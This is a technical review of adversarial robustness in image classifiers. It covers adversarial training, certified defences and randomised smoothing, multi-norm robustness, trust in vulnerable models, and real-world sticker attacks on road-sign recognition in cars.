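In an earlier version of the study, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report that they began with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed these down to 211 that presented distinct defences with public code. They could get only 46 of these to run after a few hours of work on each, mostly because the others depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. Several of the 46 papers had more than one implementation, which gave 51 real defences. The 24 exercises came from a Google self-study course and were simplified versions of published defences.

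The gap between 37 and 87 percent therefore reflects untidy code as well as the strength of the defences, and the 63 percent that survived are not necessarily robust. A successful attack doesn't prove that a particular defence is weak either, because the benchmark may have used a simplified version of it or poor settings. The best single agent broke 21 percent of the real defences in the earlier version and 30 percent in the published one. Both figures are for models available by mid-2025, so current agents can probably break more. Defences that rely on attackers lacking expertise are therefore less valuable, but defenders can also use these agents to test their own work more cheaply.

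### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Adversarial training survived the attacks of 2018, and the leading models in RobustBench still use it. Mądry and colleagues state its aim as a single problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over permitted δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack problem and the outer part is the training problem. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.1 on an image and 4.0 on its worst permitted alteration, while a second network has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. The first network is better by the standard training objective, but the second is better under adversarial training, which minimizes the worst-case loss.

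In practice, the procedure repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and run a few steps of PGD on each, using the network's current weights.
2. Keep the original labels and compute the loss on the altered images.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

A low inner maximum would guarantee robustness if it were exact, but PGD only approximates it. In a two-class problem, a cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has a probability above one half, so if the worst permitted change leaves the loss below 0.69, no attack within the budget can succeed. Training lowers only PGD's estimate of this worst-case loss, which may be too low, so testers still have to attack the finished network.

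The method needs a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for each training step at nine times the usual amount when the inner attack takes ten steps. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, because the boundary between classes has to be more complicated.

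Another difficulty is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls during training while the training loss keeps improving. The most effective remedy so far is more data, which researchers generate with diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares several such results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A network trained without generated images reached a robust accuracy of 55.27 percent. A slightly smaller one reached 63.35 percent with one million generated images and 67.31 percent with 20 million, although the 20-million run also used six times as many training epochs.

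Huang and colleagues also add a term to the loss that encourages the classifier's internal activity to resemble the diffusion model's. With 50 million generated images, this raised robust accuracy from 71.31 to 72.03 percent and clean accuracy from 94.35 to 95.13 percent.

The results with the highest robust accuracy are slightly older. In July 2026, Bunzel (2026) compiled the RobustBench results in *VanillaBench* and noted that the newest model in the ranking dated from 2024. The table shows the most robust model for each test. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

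| Images | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

After years of research on sorting small photographs into ten classes, an attacker with full access to the best network can still make it misclassify about a quarter of the photographs.

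Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would close the gap. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted curves to the results. Their largest run used 300 million generated images and reached 74 percent robust accuracy. They predict from these curves that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90 percent. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

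The plateau may partly reflect a fault in the test. In a small study, people also scored only about 90 percent on the attacked images, because roughly one image in ten no longer fitted its original label. Earlier studies suggested that a budget of 8/255 was too small to change what people see. The results probably differ because the attacks targeted different networks, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that perturbations computed against robust networks fool people more easily. If the real ceiling is 90 percent rather than 100, the best CIFAR-10 model is about 15 percentage points below it, not 25.

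Robustness to one kind of change also carries over only partly to others. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, trained for an L∞ budget of 8/255, was 91.74 percent accurate under the smaller L∞ budget of 2/255. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, it was 73.68 percent accurate, while the best network in the table for that budget reaches 87.28 percent. An L2 attacker can put the whole change into a single pixel value and move it by half its full range, which the network never met in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this failure to transfer between threat models among the main limits of adversarial training, along with poor scaling to large models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that the training does not necessarily give a network human-like categories either.

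Robustness to visible changes follows a different pattern. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models on pictures altered in ways such as coloured geometric masks, artistic restyling and blur, none of them computed against the model. Attack success fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by about 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. The larger models tended to have more training data, so the two trends are hard to separate. A network trained on masked images coped with new mask shapes but not with new colours.

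### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but rarely compare it with that of a standard model. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The table shows the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between the robust models and three reference points.

| Test | Robust models | Best standard model | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
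|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The comparison with the best standard model exaggerates the effect of adversarial training, because that model may also have a better architecture or far more training data. The architecture-matched figures, from 3.5 to 17.5 points, are closer to the drop caused by the training itself. They are still approximate, because about half of the matches use a related architecture where nobody has published a standard result for the exact one, and the standard figures come from different sources with different training methods. Many robust models also had extra training data, which could make the drop look smaller than it is.

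The averages include weak early models, so they overstate how much clean accuracy the best current models lose. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have an average clean accuracy of 93.65 percent, 5.85 points below the best standard model's 99.5 percent. These models still make about 13 times as many errors on unaltered images as the standard model. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 77.94 percent and the best standard model reaches 91 percent, so the robust models' error rate is about two and a half times as high.

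A robust network can be expected to lose some clean accuracy if non-robust features help to predict the label, because it has to ignore them. But the size of the loss varies. Huang and colleagues' method raised clean and robust accuracy together, and two of the 184 robust models that Bunzel could match with standard counterparts were more accurate than those counterparts, by about 0.4 points each.

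### Proof by bound propagation

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a budget changes the model's output for a given input. It holds against future attacks as well as known ones, so it ends the cycle of defence and attack for the perturbations it covers.

One method, interval bound propagation, follows the whole set of permitted images through the network at once. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out the calculation for a layer with weights W and constants b. If the inputs lie in intervals with centres μ and half-widths r, the outputs before the activation function lie in intervals with

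centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. An increasing activation function such as ReLU can then be applied to both ends of each interval. At the last layer, the method computes a lower limit for the correct class's score minus each other class's score. If every lower limit is positive, the label cannot change.

The two-pixel classifier with the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ shows the simplest case. At the image (0.50, 0.70), the range of scores is centred on 0.10. With a budget of 0.01, the half-width is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.05, so the score lies between 0.05 and 0.15 and the image has a certificate. With a budget of 0.03, the score lies between −0.05 and 0.25, and in this case the proof fails because an adversarial example exists.

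In deeper networks, the proof can fail even when the network is robust. Suppose two hidden neurons both output the value of the same pixel, and the final score is the first minus the second plus 0.1. The score is always 0.1. But if the pixel can vary from 0.4 to 0.6, the method treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently over that range, and so bounds the score between −0.1 and 0.3. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the method rarely produces a useful certificate for a standard network.

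Designers therefore train networks to have tight bounds by including the bounds in the loss. The perturbation budget usually has to grow gradually. In one experiment in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), it rises from zero to 8/255 over the first half of training. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, all recent leading certified training methods build on interval bounds.

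A second approach limits how fast the scores can change, using a bound called a Lipschitz constant. If a network's design ensures that no score changes by more than 1 when the image moves an L2 distance of 1, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance. A lead of 1.0 for the correct class then guarantees that the label stays the same within a radius of 0.5. Computing the certificate takes a single pass through the network, but the constraint restricts what the network can learn.

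### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns almost any classifier into one with a certificate. Given an image, it proceeds as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Have the original classifier label each copy.
3. Output the most common label, and use its share of the votes to estimate p, the probability that a noisy copy receives this label.

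The certified L2 radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The formula follows from a fact that *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified networks, describes. Moving the image by an L2 distance d lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most d/σ, whatever the original classifier is. The label is safe as long as p stays above 0.5, where Φ⁻¹(p) is zero. An attacker therefore has to move the image by at least σΦ⁻¹(p) to change it.

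With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over all of them alters each by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Dividing the radius by the square root of the number of values turns any L2 certificate into an L∞ one. Changing every value by 4/255, a common ImageNet budget, gives an L2 length of about 6.1, more than five times the certified radius. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same certified radius would cover an even change of about 5/255.

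A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but the added noise also obscures the image, so p falls and the classifier makes more mistakes. The number of samples also limits the radius. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 10,000 noisy copies and a 0.1 percent risk of error to find a lower bound for p, and the classifier gives no answer if this bound is below 0.5. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the bound is only about 0.9993, so the radius at σ = 0.5 cannot exceed about 1.6.

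*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network for each image and may certify an image wrongly, typically with a probability below 0.1 percent. The paper considers this risk unacceptable for security-critical uses. The amount of computation is the more general obstacle, since a risk of one in a thousand is small compared with the share of images that receive no certificate.

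Recent certified accuracies look high but cover only small changes to an image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 84.3 percent at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1 percent at a radius of 3.0, compared with 69.8 and 29.2 percent for the best earlier method in its comparison. An L1 radius of 3.0 allows an attacker to change three pixel values from black to white, or all 3,072 values by a quarter of a brightness step each. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L1 length of about 96. The new method also replaces part of the network with a linear approximation around each image, so its result is a strict proof only if there is also a proven limit on the approximation's error.

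*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that smoothing and networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant give the best certified results for L2 budgets. Huang and colleagues note that certified models often run slowly or do worse under actual attacks than adversarially trained ones. A designer who wants provable robustness may therefore have to accept a network that probably resists fewer attacks than an adversarially trained one.

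### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes in its threat model. Shifting the whole picture by one pixel or adding a printed patch can move an image far outside a small L2 radius, where the proof no longer applies. Enlarging the radius is not always an improvement either. The certified MNIST network gave the same answer even after the changes made people read the digits differently.

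Certified accuracy is also measured on a test set, as the share of labelled images for which the model is both correct and provably stable. It predicts performance on new images only if they come from the same source. A new image has no label to check the answer against, so its certificate guarantees only that the model gives the same answer for every image within the radius. A model that mistakes a dog in fog for a wolf may therefore have a valid certificate for "wolf".

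## The 2020 survey by Ren, Zheng, Qin and Liu

Ren and colleagues published their survey in the journal *Engineering* in 2020. They describe the leading attacks and defences and judge how well the defences work, but report no new experiments. The survey's newest reference dates from July 2019, before researchers had AutoAttack and RobustBench as a common test of robustness.

Most of the attacks it describes target image classifiers, but a separate section covers other kinds of data, where an attacker has different changes available:

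- **3D points.** A laser scanner records an object as a cloud of points. An attacker can shift points, or delete the ones that contribute most to the correct answer.
- **Audio.** Altered recordings made a speech recogniser produce the wrong text, even after MP3 compression. They stopped working when played through the air, until later attackers simulated the distortion and noise in their calculations.
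- **Text.** An attacker inserts, deletes or swaps characters and words. Without access to the model, the attacker can find the influential words by removing each one and watching the model's confidence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Here a program learns to act by trial and error, for example in a video game. Perturbing what it sees usually halved its performance, and one attack saved effort by perturbing only a few well-chosen moments.

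The usual norms do not suit all of these changes. It is more natural to measure point deletion by the number of points removed, and text edits by how much the meaning changes.

### Heuristic and certified defences

Ren and colleagues sort defences by the evidence that they work. Heuristic defences have performed well against particular attacks, while certified defences have a proven minimum accuracy against a defined class of attacks. Heuristic defences include adversarial training, randomisation (such as resizing each image by a random amount) and denoising, which tries to remove the perturbation.

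The survey describes every defence before its section on certificates as heuristic, but two of the randomisation methods among them add noise and come with proofs of how large a perturbation they withstand. Both were forerunners of randomised smoothing, now one of the main ways to obtain a certificate.

Ren and colleagues found that adversarial training with PGD was the most effective defence. However, the distributionally adversarial attack, which they call the strongest then known, still reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained this way to 44.71 percent and that of an MNIST model to 88.56 percent. This attack optimises the perturbations of many images together instead of one at a time. Zheng and Ren had helped to develop it, and elsewhere they report that it ranked second on the public leaderboards for such attacks. The choice of attack makes little difference to the conclusion,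 because ordinary PGD had already reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to almost the same level.

The main objection to adversarial training was the computing time it required. Training a simplified CIFAR-10 network took about three days on one graphics processor. The network that won a 2018 defence competition on ImageNet took 52 hours on 128 processors, equivalent to about 277 days on one. That network also had a denoising component, but this added only 3 percentage points to a baseline of about 50 percent, so most of its robustness came from adversarial training.

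Certified defences offered real but weak guarantees. One of the better results limited the error on CIFAR-10 to 36.4 percent, down from 80 percent for earlier methods, at a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. Interval bounds, a popular approach at the time, did not scale to very deep networks or large image datasets.

### The count of broken defences

Ren and colleagues write that eight of the nine ICLR 2018 defences had obfuscated gradients and that new attacks broke seven. Athalye and colleagues, the source for these figures, counted seven with obfuscated gradients, not eight. They broke six of those completely and one partially, so the survey's figure for broken defences is correct only if a partial break counts.

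The nine were also not all of the conference's defences, because Athalye and colleagues left out two with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against black-box attacks. The two defences without obfuscated gradients were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a related method that added training examples computed against an earlier model. The new attacks did not refute either method's claims, so the miscount does not affect the survey's preference for adversarial training.

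The partially broken defence, Defense-GAN, replaces each input with the closest image that an image-generating network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found misclassified images that this network could produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged and have an accuracy of zero. The real version finds the closest image only imperfectly, which disrupted the attack. Its remaining accuracy therefore comes more from this flaw than from the idea behind the defence.

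### The cause of adversarial examples

Ren and colleagues end with three unresolved challenges, the first of which is to explain what causes adversarial examples. Early researchers had blamed network architecture and training methods, which suggested that a better design would solve the problem. Ren and colleagues see the failure of defences with obfuscated gradients as evidence against this view.

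One such defence, thermometer encoding, was a direct attempt to make networks less linear. It turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its developers reported 80 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30 percent, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The failure is weak evidence on whether linearity causes adversarial examples, because a network can respond almost linearly to the encoded values too.

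Ren and colleagues favour two other causes, high-dimensional geometry and a shortage of training data. The geometric explanation has since weakened, because classes of natural images are too localised for the main theorems to apply. Millions of generated training images have raised robust accuracy considerably, which strengthens the case that data is a cause. The survey does not mention non-robust features, although Ilyas and colleagues published their paper on them in 2019. Newer explanations have also appeared, including the one in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). As of 2026, researchers have not agreed on a single explanation.

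### Robustness to several norms at once

The next challenge Ren and colleagues discuss is whether any network and training method can produce a decision boundary that is robust under every norm. They answer no, for two reasons. Networks trained against L∞ attacks remained vulnerable to attacks under other norms, and a proof for data on two concentric spheres showed that the best boundary for L2 differs from the best one for L∞.

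The proof is weaker support than it seems because it shows only that no boundary can be the best possible for both norms. A boundary could still be good enough for both at the perturbation budgets that matter. The survey itself describes a partial exception, an MNIST digit classifier that resisted L0, L2 and L∞ attacks. It picks the class whose statistical model best fits the image.

The norms conflict because they permit different changes. Typical budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. An L1 attacker can switch 12 pixel values from black to white, which the L∞ budget forbids, while an L∞ attacker who changes every value by 8/255 uses eight times the L1 budget. Researchers measure robustness to all of these attackers with union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change in every norm. Union accuracy cannot exceed the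 lowest accuracy for a single norm, but it can be much lower. If a model withstands only L1 attacks on half of the images and only L∞ attacks on the other half, its union accuracy is zero.

In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network against different attackers at these budgets. For the last row of the table, they chose L1 or L∞ at random for each batch of training images. All the results shown are for ordinary gradient descent.

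| Attacks used in training | Unaltered images | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 78.60% | 45.81% | 58.20% | 8.05% | 8.05% |
| L2 | 87.58% | 25.91% | 65.53% | 25.00% | 20.52% |
| L1 | 84.08% | 17.10% | 59.15% | 53.05% | 17.10% |
| L1 and L∞ | 79.21% | 40.84% | 64.86% | 52.15% | 40.37% |

The network trained only against L∞ attacks performs respectably except against L1 attacks. Training against both lowered L∞ accuracy by 5 points and raised union accuracy fivefold. Although the resulting network was not trained against L2 attacks, it resisted them almost as well as the network trained only against them. Jiang and Singh (2024) give a geometric reason in *RAMP*: at these budgets, blends of permitted L1 and L∞ changes cover most of the permitted L2 changes.

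Yan and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and compares them with one another. With L∞ training alone, it kept 30.97 percent accuracy under L∞ attacks and 32.59 percent under L1 attacks, and its union accuracy was 28.10 percent. Adding L1 attacks to the training raised union accuracy only to 29.62 percent. L∞ training therefore does not always cause accuracy to collapse under L1 attacks, and the architecture affects whether it does. However, this transformer was less robust overall than the small network trained against both norms.

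A designer has to decide how to combine the norms in the training loss. Suppose an image has losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 2.4 under the three attacks, and a change to the weights would make them 0.1, 0.2 and 2.5. The change would lower the average loss from 1.0 to 0.93 but raise the largest loss, so it would be an improvement only if the designer trains on the average rather than the worst case. Jiang and Singh report that worst-case training gives better union accuracy but lower clean accuracy, and that picking one norm at random for each step takes much less computation than running all three attacks.

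They also found that a network trained against L∞ attacks loses much of its L∞ robustness after a single pass of further training on L1 examples. To reduce this loss, they take the images that the network still classifies correctly under L∞ attack and penalise any difference between its predictions for the L1 and L∞ versions. Union accuracy reached 53.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 29.1 percent on ImageNet. By comparison, the best CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench correctly classifies about 75 percent of images under L∞ attacks alone.

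Such figures are hard to interpret without their budgets. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) report a union accuracy of 59.9 percent on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 2/255 in L∞. Union accuracy was 37.5 percent when the L2 budget was 1.5 and the L∞ budget 8/255, with the same L1 budget. L1 attacks reduced accuracy the most in the first test and L2 attacks in the second, so the norm that limits union accuracy also depends on the budgets.

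In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that a single set of weights forces a compromise between norms. Their network has several versions of its most sensitive layers, each specialised for unaltered images or for one norm, and a router selects a version for each input. Union accuracy was 18.23 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86 percent for the better of two earlier methods, and 39.65 percent on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 37.52 percent.

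However, the router gives an attacker something new to exploit. Zhang and Wang tested an L∞ attack that steers an image to the layers specialised for L1 and makes them misclassify it. The attack reduced accuracy to 14.58 percent on CIFAR-100 and 38.18 percent on the ImageNet subset. If the attack stayed within the usual L∞ budget, union accuracy can be no higher than these figures, so the advantage over the earlier method disappears on CIFAR-100 and mostly disappears on the ImageNet subset. With a looser rule for choosing the specialised layers, accuracy on the ImageNet subset was 47.53 percent under AutoAttack's L∞ test but 15.67 percent under the steering attack.

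Attacks under three norms are also only a small part of what an attacker can do. When Jiang and Singh tested their approach on kinds of attack not used in training, union accuracy was 26.1 percent. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes a benchmark of 16 models, nine attack types and 20 strengths in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. That result depends on how severe the strongest settings are, but it is consistent with Jiang and Singh's. The survey's "no" still holds in 2026, though a single network can now resist attacks under three norms on roughly half of CIFAR-10 images at common budgets.

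### A defence that is both effective and efficient

The remaining challenge is to find a defence against white-box attacks that is both effective and computationally efficient. In 2020, adversarial training was effective but slow. Most randomisation and denoising methods took seconds to set up but failed against adaptive attacks.

Adversarial training on small images has become much faster. Jin and colleagues needed 309 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 with a small network, so 100 passes would take less than nine hours. Yan and colleagues trained a network with 193 million weights for 100 passes in about 52 hours on consumer graphics cards. Better hardware probably explains part of the improvement. The most robust models still need far more computation because they also train on generated images, and they remain far from fully robust.

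Alternatives that need less computation have continued to fail in familiar ways. Diffusion-based purification, a modern form of denoising, uses an image generator to clean each input before classification. Talluri cites work by Kassis and colleagues in which this defence collapsed once the attacker computed the gradients correctly and properly sampled the defence's randomness. Certificates have improved, but they still cover only small changes or require a lot of computation, so the challenge remains open.

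### What the survey leaves out

Ren and colleagues report how accurate defended models are under attack but not on unaltered images, so readers cannot tell how much the defenses reduce accuracy in everyday use. They also define their threat models only by what the attacker knows, and do not examine what real attackers want or whether their changes need to be invisible.

The survey does not discuss trust or interpretability. The word "trust" appears only in the name of an algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, and interpretability appears only in the titles of two references. Ren and colleagues call adversarial examples "a significant obstacle to the mass deployment" of deep learning, but they do not argue which uses the weakness rules out. Their remedies all aim to make the model more robust or detect altered inputs. They do not consider how a larger system could limit the harm from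 a wrong answer, or when a person would be justified in relying on a model that an attacker can fool.

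## Does vulnerability to small perturbations make a system untrustworthy?

Whether a person should rely on a model that an attacker can fool depends on what the person is relying on it to do. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call the expected behaviour a contract, which people may write down or merely assume. They use it to separate three ideas:

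- **Trust** is an attitude. A person trusts a model with a contract if the person believes that the model can keep to it, and accepts the risk that it won't.
- **Trustworthiness** is a property of the model, namely that it can keep to the contract.
- **Warranted trust** is trust that the model's trustworthiness has caused.

Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic program because its interface looks professional. The program's predictions may also be accurate, since a company with a large budget may produce both. The trust is still unwarranted, because the doctor would trust the program just as much if its predictions got worse. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for this by measuring how much people trust a model, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes with the model's quality, the more of it is warranted.

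A contract also depends on context. A medical classifier may be trustworthy only for patients like those in its training data. Distrust involves a belief that the model may break the contract, so it is more than a lack of trust. Distrust is warranted if it is caused by the model's inability to keep the contract.

Many policy documents use "trustworthy" more broadly. *Update Opacity* (2026) distinguishes reliability, meaning that a system keeps performing as intended, from trustworthiness, which in European policy also covers matters such as privacy, transparency and accountability. It cites an international standard that defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet people's expectations "in a verifiable way". Adversarial examples mainly affect a system's reliability and people's ability to verify it.

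### The argument from nearby errors

The case against trusting a vulnerable classifier has four premises:

1. Reliance on a classifier is warranted only if its errors stay acceptable on the inputs it will meet.
2. Test accuracy is an average over inputs from one distribution.
3. Close to ordinary inputs lie other inputs that the network gets wrong.
4. The classifier will meet some of these.

It follows that test accuracy alone does not warrant reliance on the classifier.

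The standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested and the adversarially trained one from Huang and colleagues both have a clean accuracy of about 95 percent, but the first has a robust accuracy of zero and the second 72 percent. Someone who judged them by test accuracy would trust them about equally. By the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, this trust can be warranted for ordinary photographs but not for photographs that an attacker may have altered, because it would be the same whether or not the network could withstand the attack.

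Jacovi and colleagues describe trust based on a model's results as trust in the evaluation, which requires test inputs that match the ones the model will later receive. They add that developers can build test sets for particular contracts, including adversarial robustness, so their argument allows trust based on testing if the test covers the contract in question. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) analyses failures in settings such as law and medicine that accuracy scores only partly captured. Its cases were chosen for this property, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

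Whether a system's errors are acceptable depends on their cost as well as their frequency. Suppose one input in a thousand comes from an attacker, and a classifier mislabels all of those and 2 percent of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 2.1 percent, barely above the 2 percent that a test on ordinary inputs would show. But if an ordinary error costs $1 and a successful attack costs $10,000, a million inputs lead to about $20,000 in losses from ordinary errors and $10 million from attacks.

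The argument's conclusion is about the evidence for a classifier's safety. The classifier might be safe for its purpose even if nobody has shown it, in which case people have no good reason to trust or distrust it. To conclude that it is untrustworthy, we would also need to show that it will encounter enough harmful inputs, or sufficiently harmful ones, to break its contract.

It is well established that neural networks make errors on inputs close to ordinary ones. Attacks find such inputs near almost every image for standard networks, and near about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images for the best robust network. It is much less certain that a system in use will encounter them, because random noise almost never produces them and someone usually has to create them deliberately.

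### Eyeglass frames and altered road signs

An attacker who can send a file to a model can set every pixel exactly. A camera makes this harder, because distance, angle and lighting all change the pixels. The earliest physical attacks showed that a pattern could survive these changes. In *Accessorize to a crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed computed patterns on eyeglass frames, which let the wearer evade a face-recognition system or pass as another person. They mainly studied attackers with full access to the model but also demonstrated similar techniques without it.

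*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes an attack on a real stop sign using black and white stickers. The target classifier gave the sign the wrong label the attackers had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon challenged these results. The classifier in the sticker experiment only had to name a sign, but a car needs a detector, which also has to find the sign in the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes several such exchanges. One team reported that physical attacks failed under realistic changes of view, and another then made a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle. The paper's own attack puts a sticker with small dots on the camera instead of altering the object.

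Later attacks did fool detectors, but mostly ones that researchers had trained themselves. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. Each attack used stickers to hide a sign from the car. The researchers computed the stickers using two publicly available detectors because the cars' software is secret. They then drove each car at 5 miles per hour across an empty rooftop car park towards a stop sign or a 25-mile-per-hour sign. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

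Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute detector. All three runs failed in 28 combinations and succeeded in the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, while the original papers had reported that their attacks transferred to other detectors 51.6 percent of the time on average. Published transfer rates also predicted success poorly. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8 percent, failed on every car, and one of the two successes came from the attack with the lowest, 18.9 percent.

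Three runs are too few to show how often an attack works for any one combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. But the attacks failed in 84 of the 90 runs, so the low overall success rate is fairly reliable for these cars and attacks.

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason in the cars' memory. They showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes the car register a fake sign needs to succeed only once.

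The difference can be large. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. An attack that has a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign each time has only a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of hiding it all ten times. A fake sign that has only a 10 percent chance of fooling the car each time has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of registering at least once. Real chances are not independent, because consecutive frames look alike, but the effect is in the same direction. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from roughly 50 to 90 percent to 6.6 percent or less, even though the attacker had the detector's weights.

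However, memory cannot explain every failed attack on the road. The one car without it resisted every attack on its stop-sign function, and two attacks fooled a car that has it. The road tests also covered only attacks that hide real signs. Attacks that use fake signs, which memory makes easier, may be more dangerous.

### What real attackers do

Even when an adversarial perturbation works, an attacker may prefer another method. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes less expertise than computing stickers and works under any lighting. Signs also blow down, and people wear shirts with road signs printed on them, so the designers of a self-driving car have to cope with missing and misleading signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues therefore question whether a detector that resists tiny perturbations would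 be an improvement if it did worse on ordinary signs. They also argue that an attacker at a guarded entrance would prefer a good disguise to the eyeglass frames, because the disguise would fool both the guard and the camera.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector identifies phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

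Attackers can also use expertise in place of computation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject and needed 320 and 608 queries respectively. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that achieves their goal, and that researchers rarely measure that cost. Of the 88 adversarial machine learning papers they found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attackers' labour.

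More recent work supports this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still cites the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. Outsiders normally can't access such a system's weights or query it. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks without access to the weights work less well on commercial cloud services than research papers suggest.

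This evidence has gaps. A public database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. The phishing sample is also biased, because it contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain. Gradient attacks often produce wrong answers with high confidence, and a page that the detector confidently judged harmless would never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Computed attacks are also becoming easier to produce, since language models can now write some that used to require a specialist.

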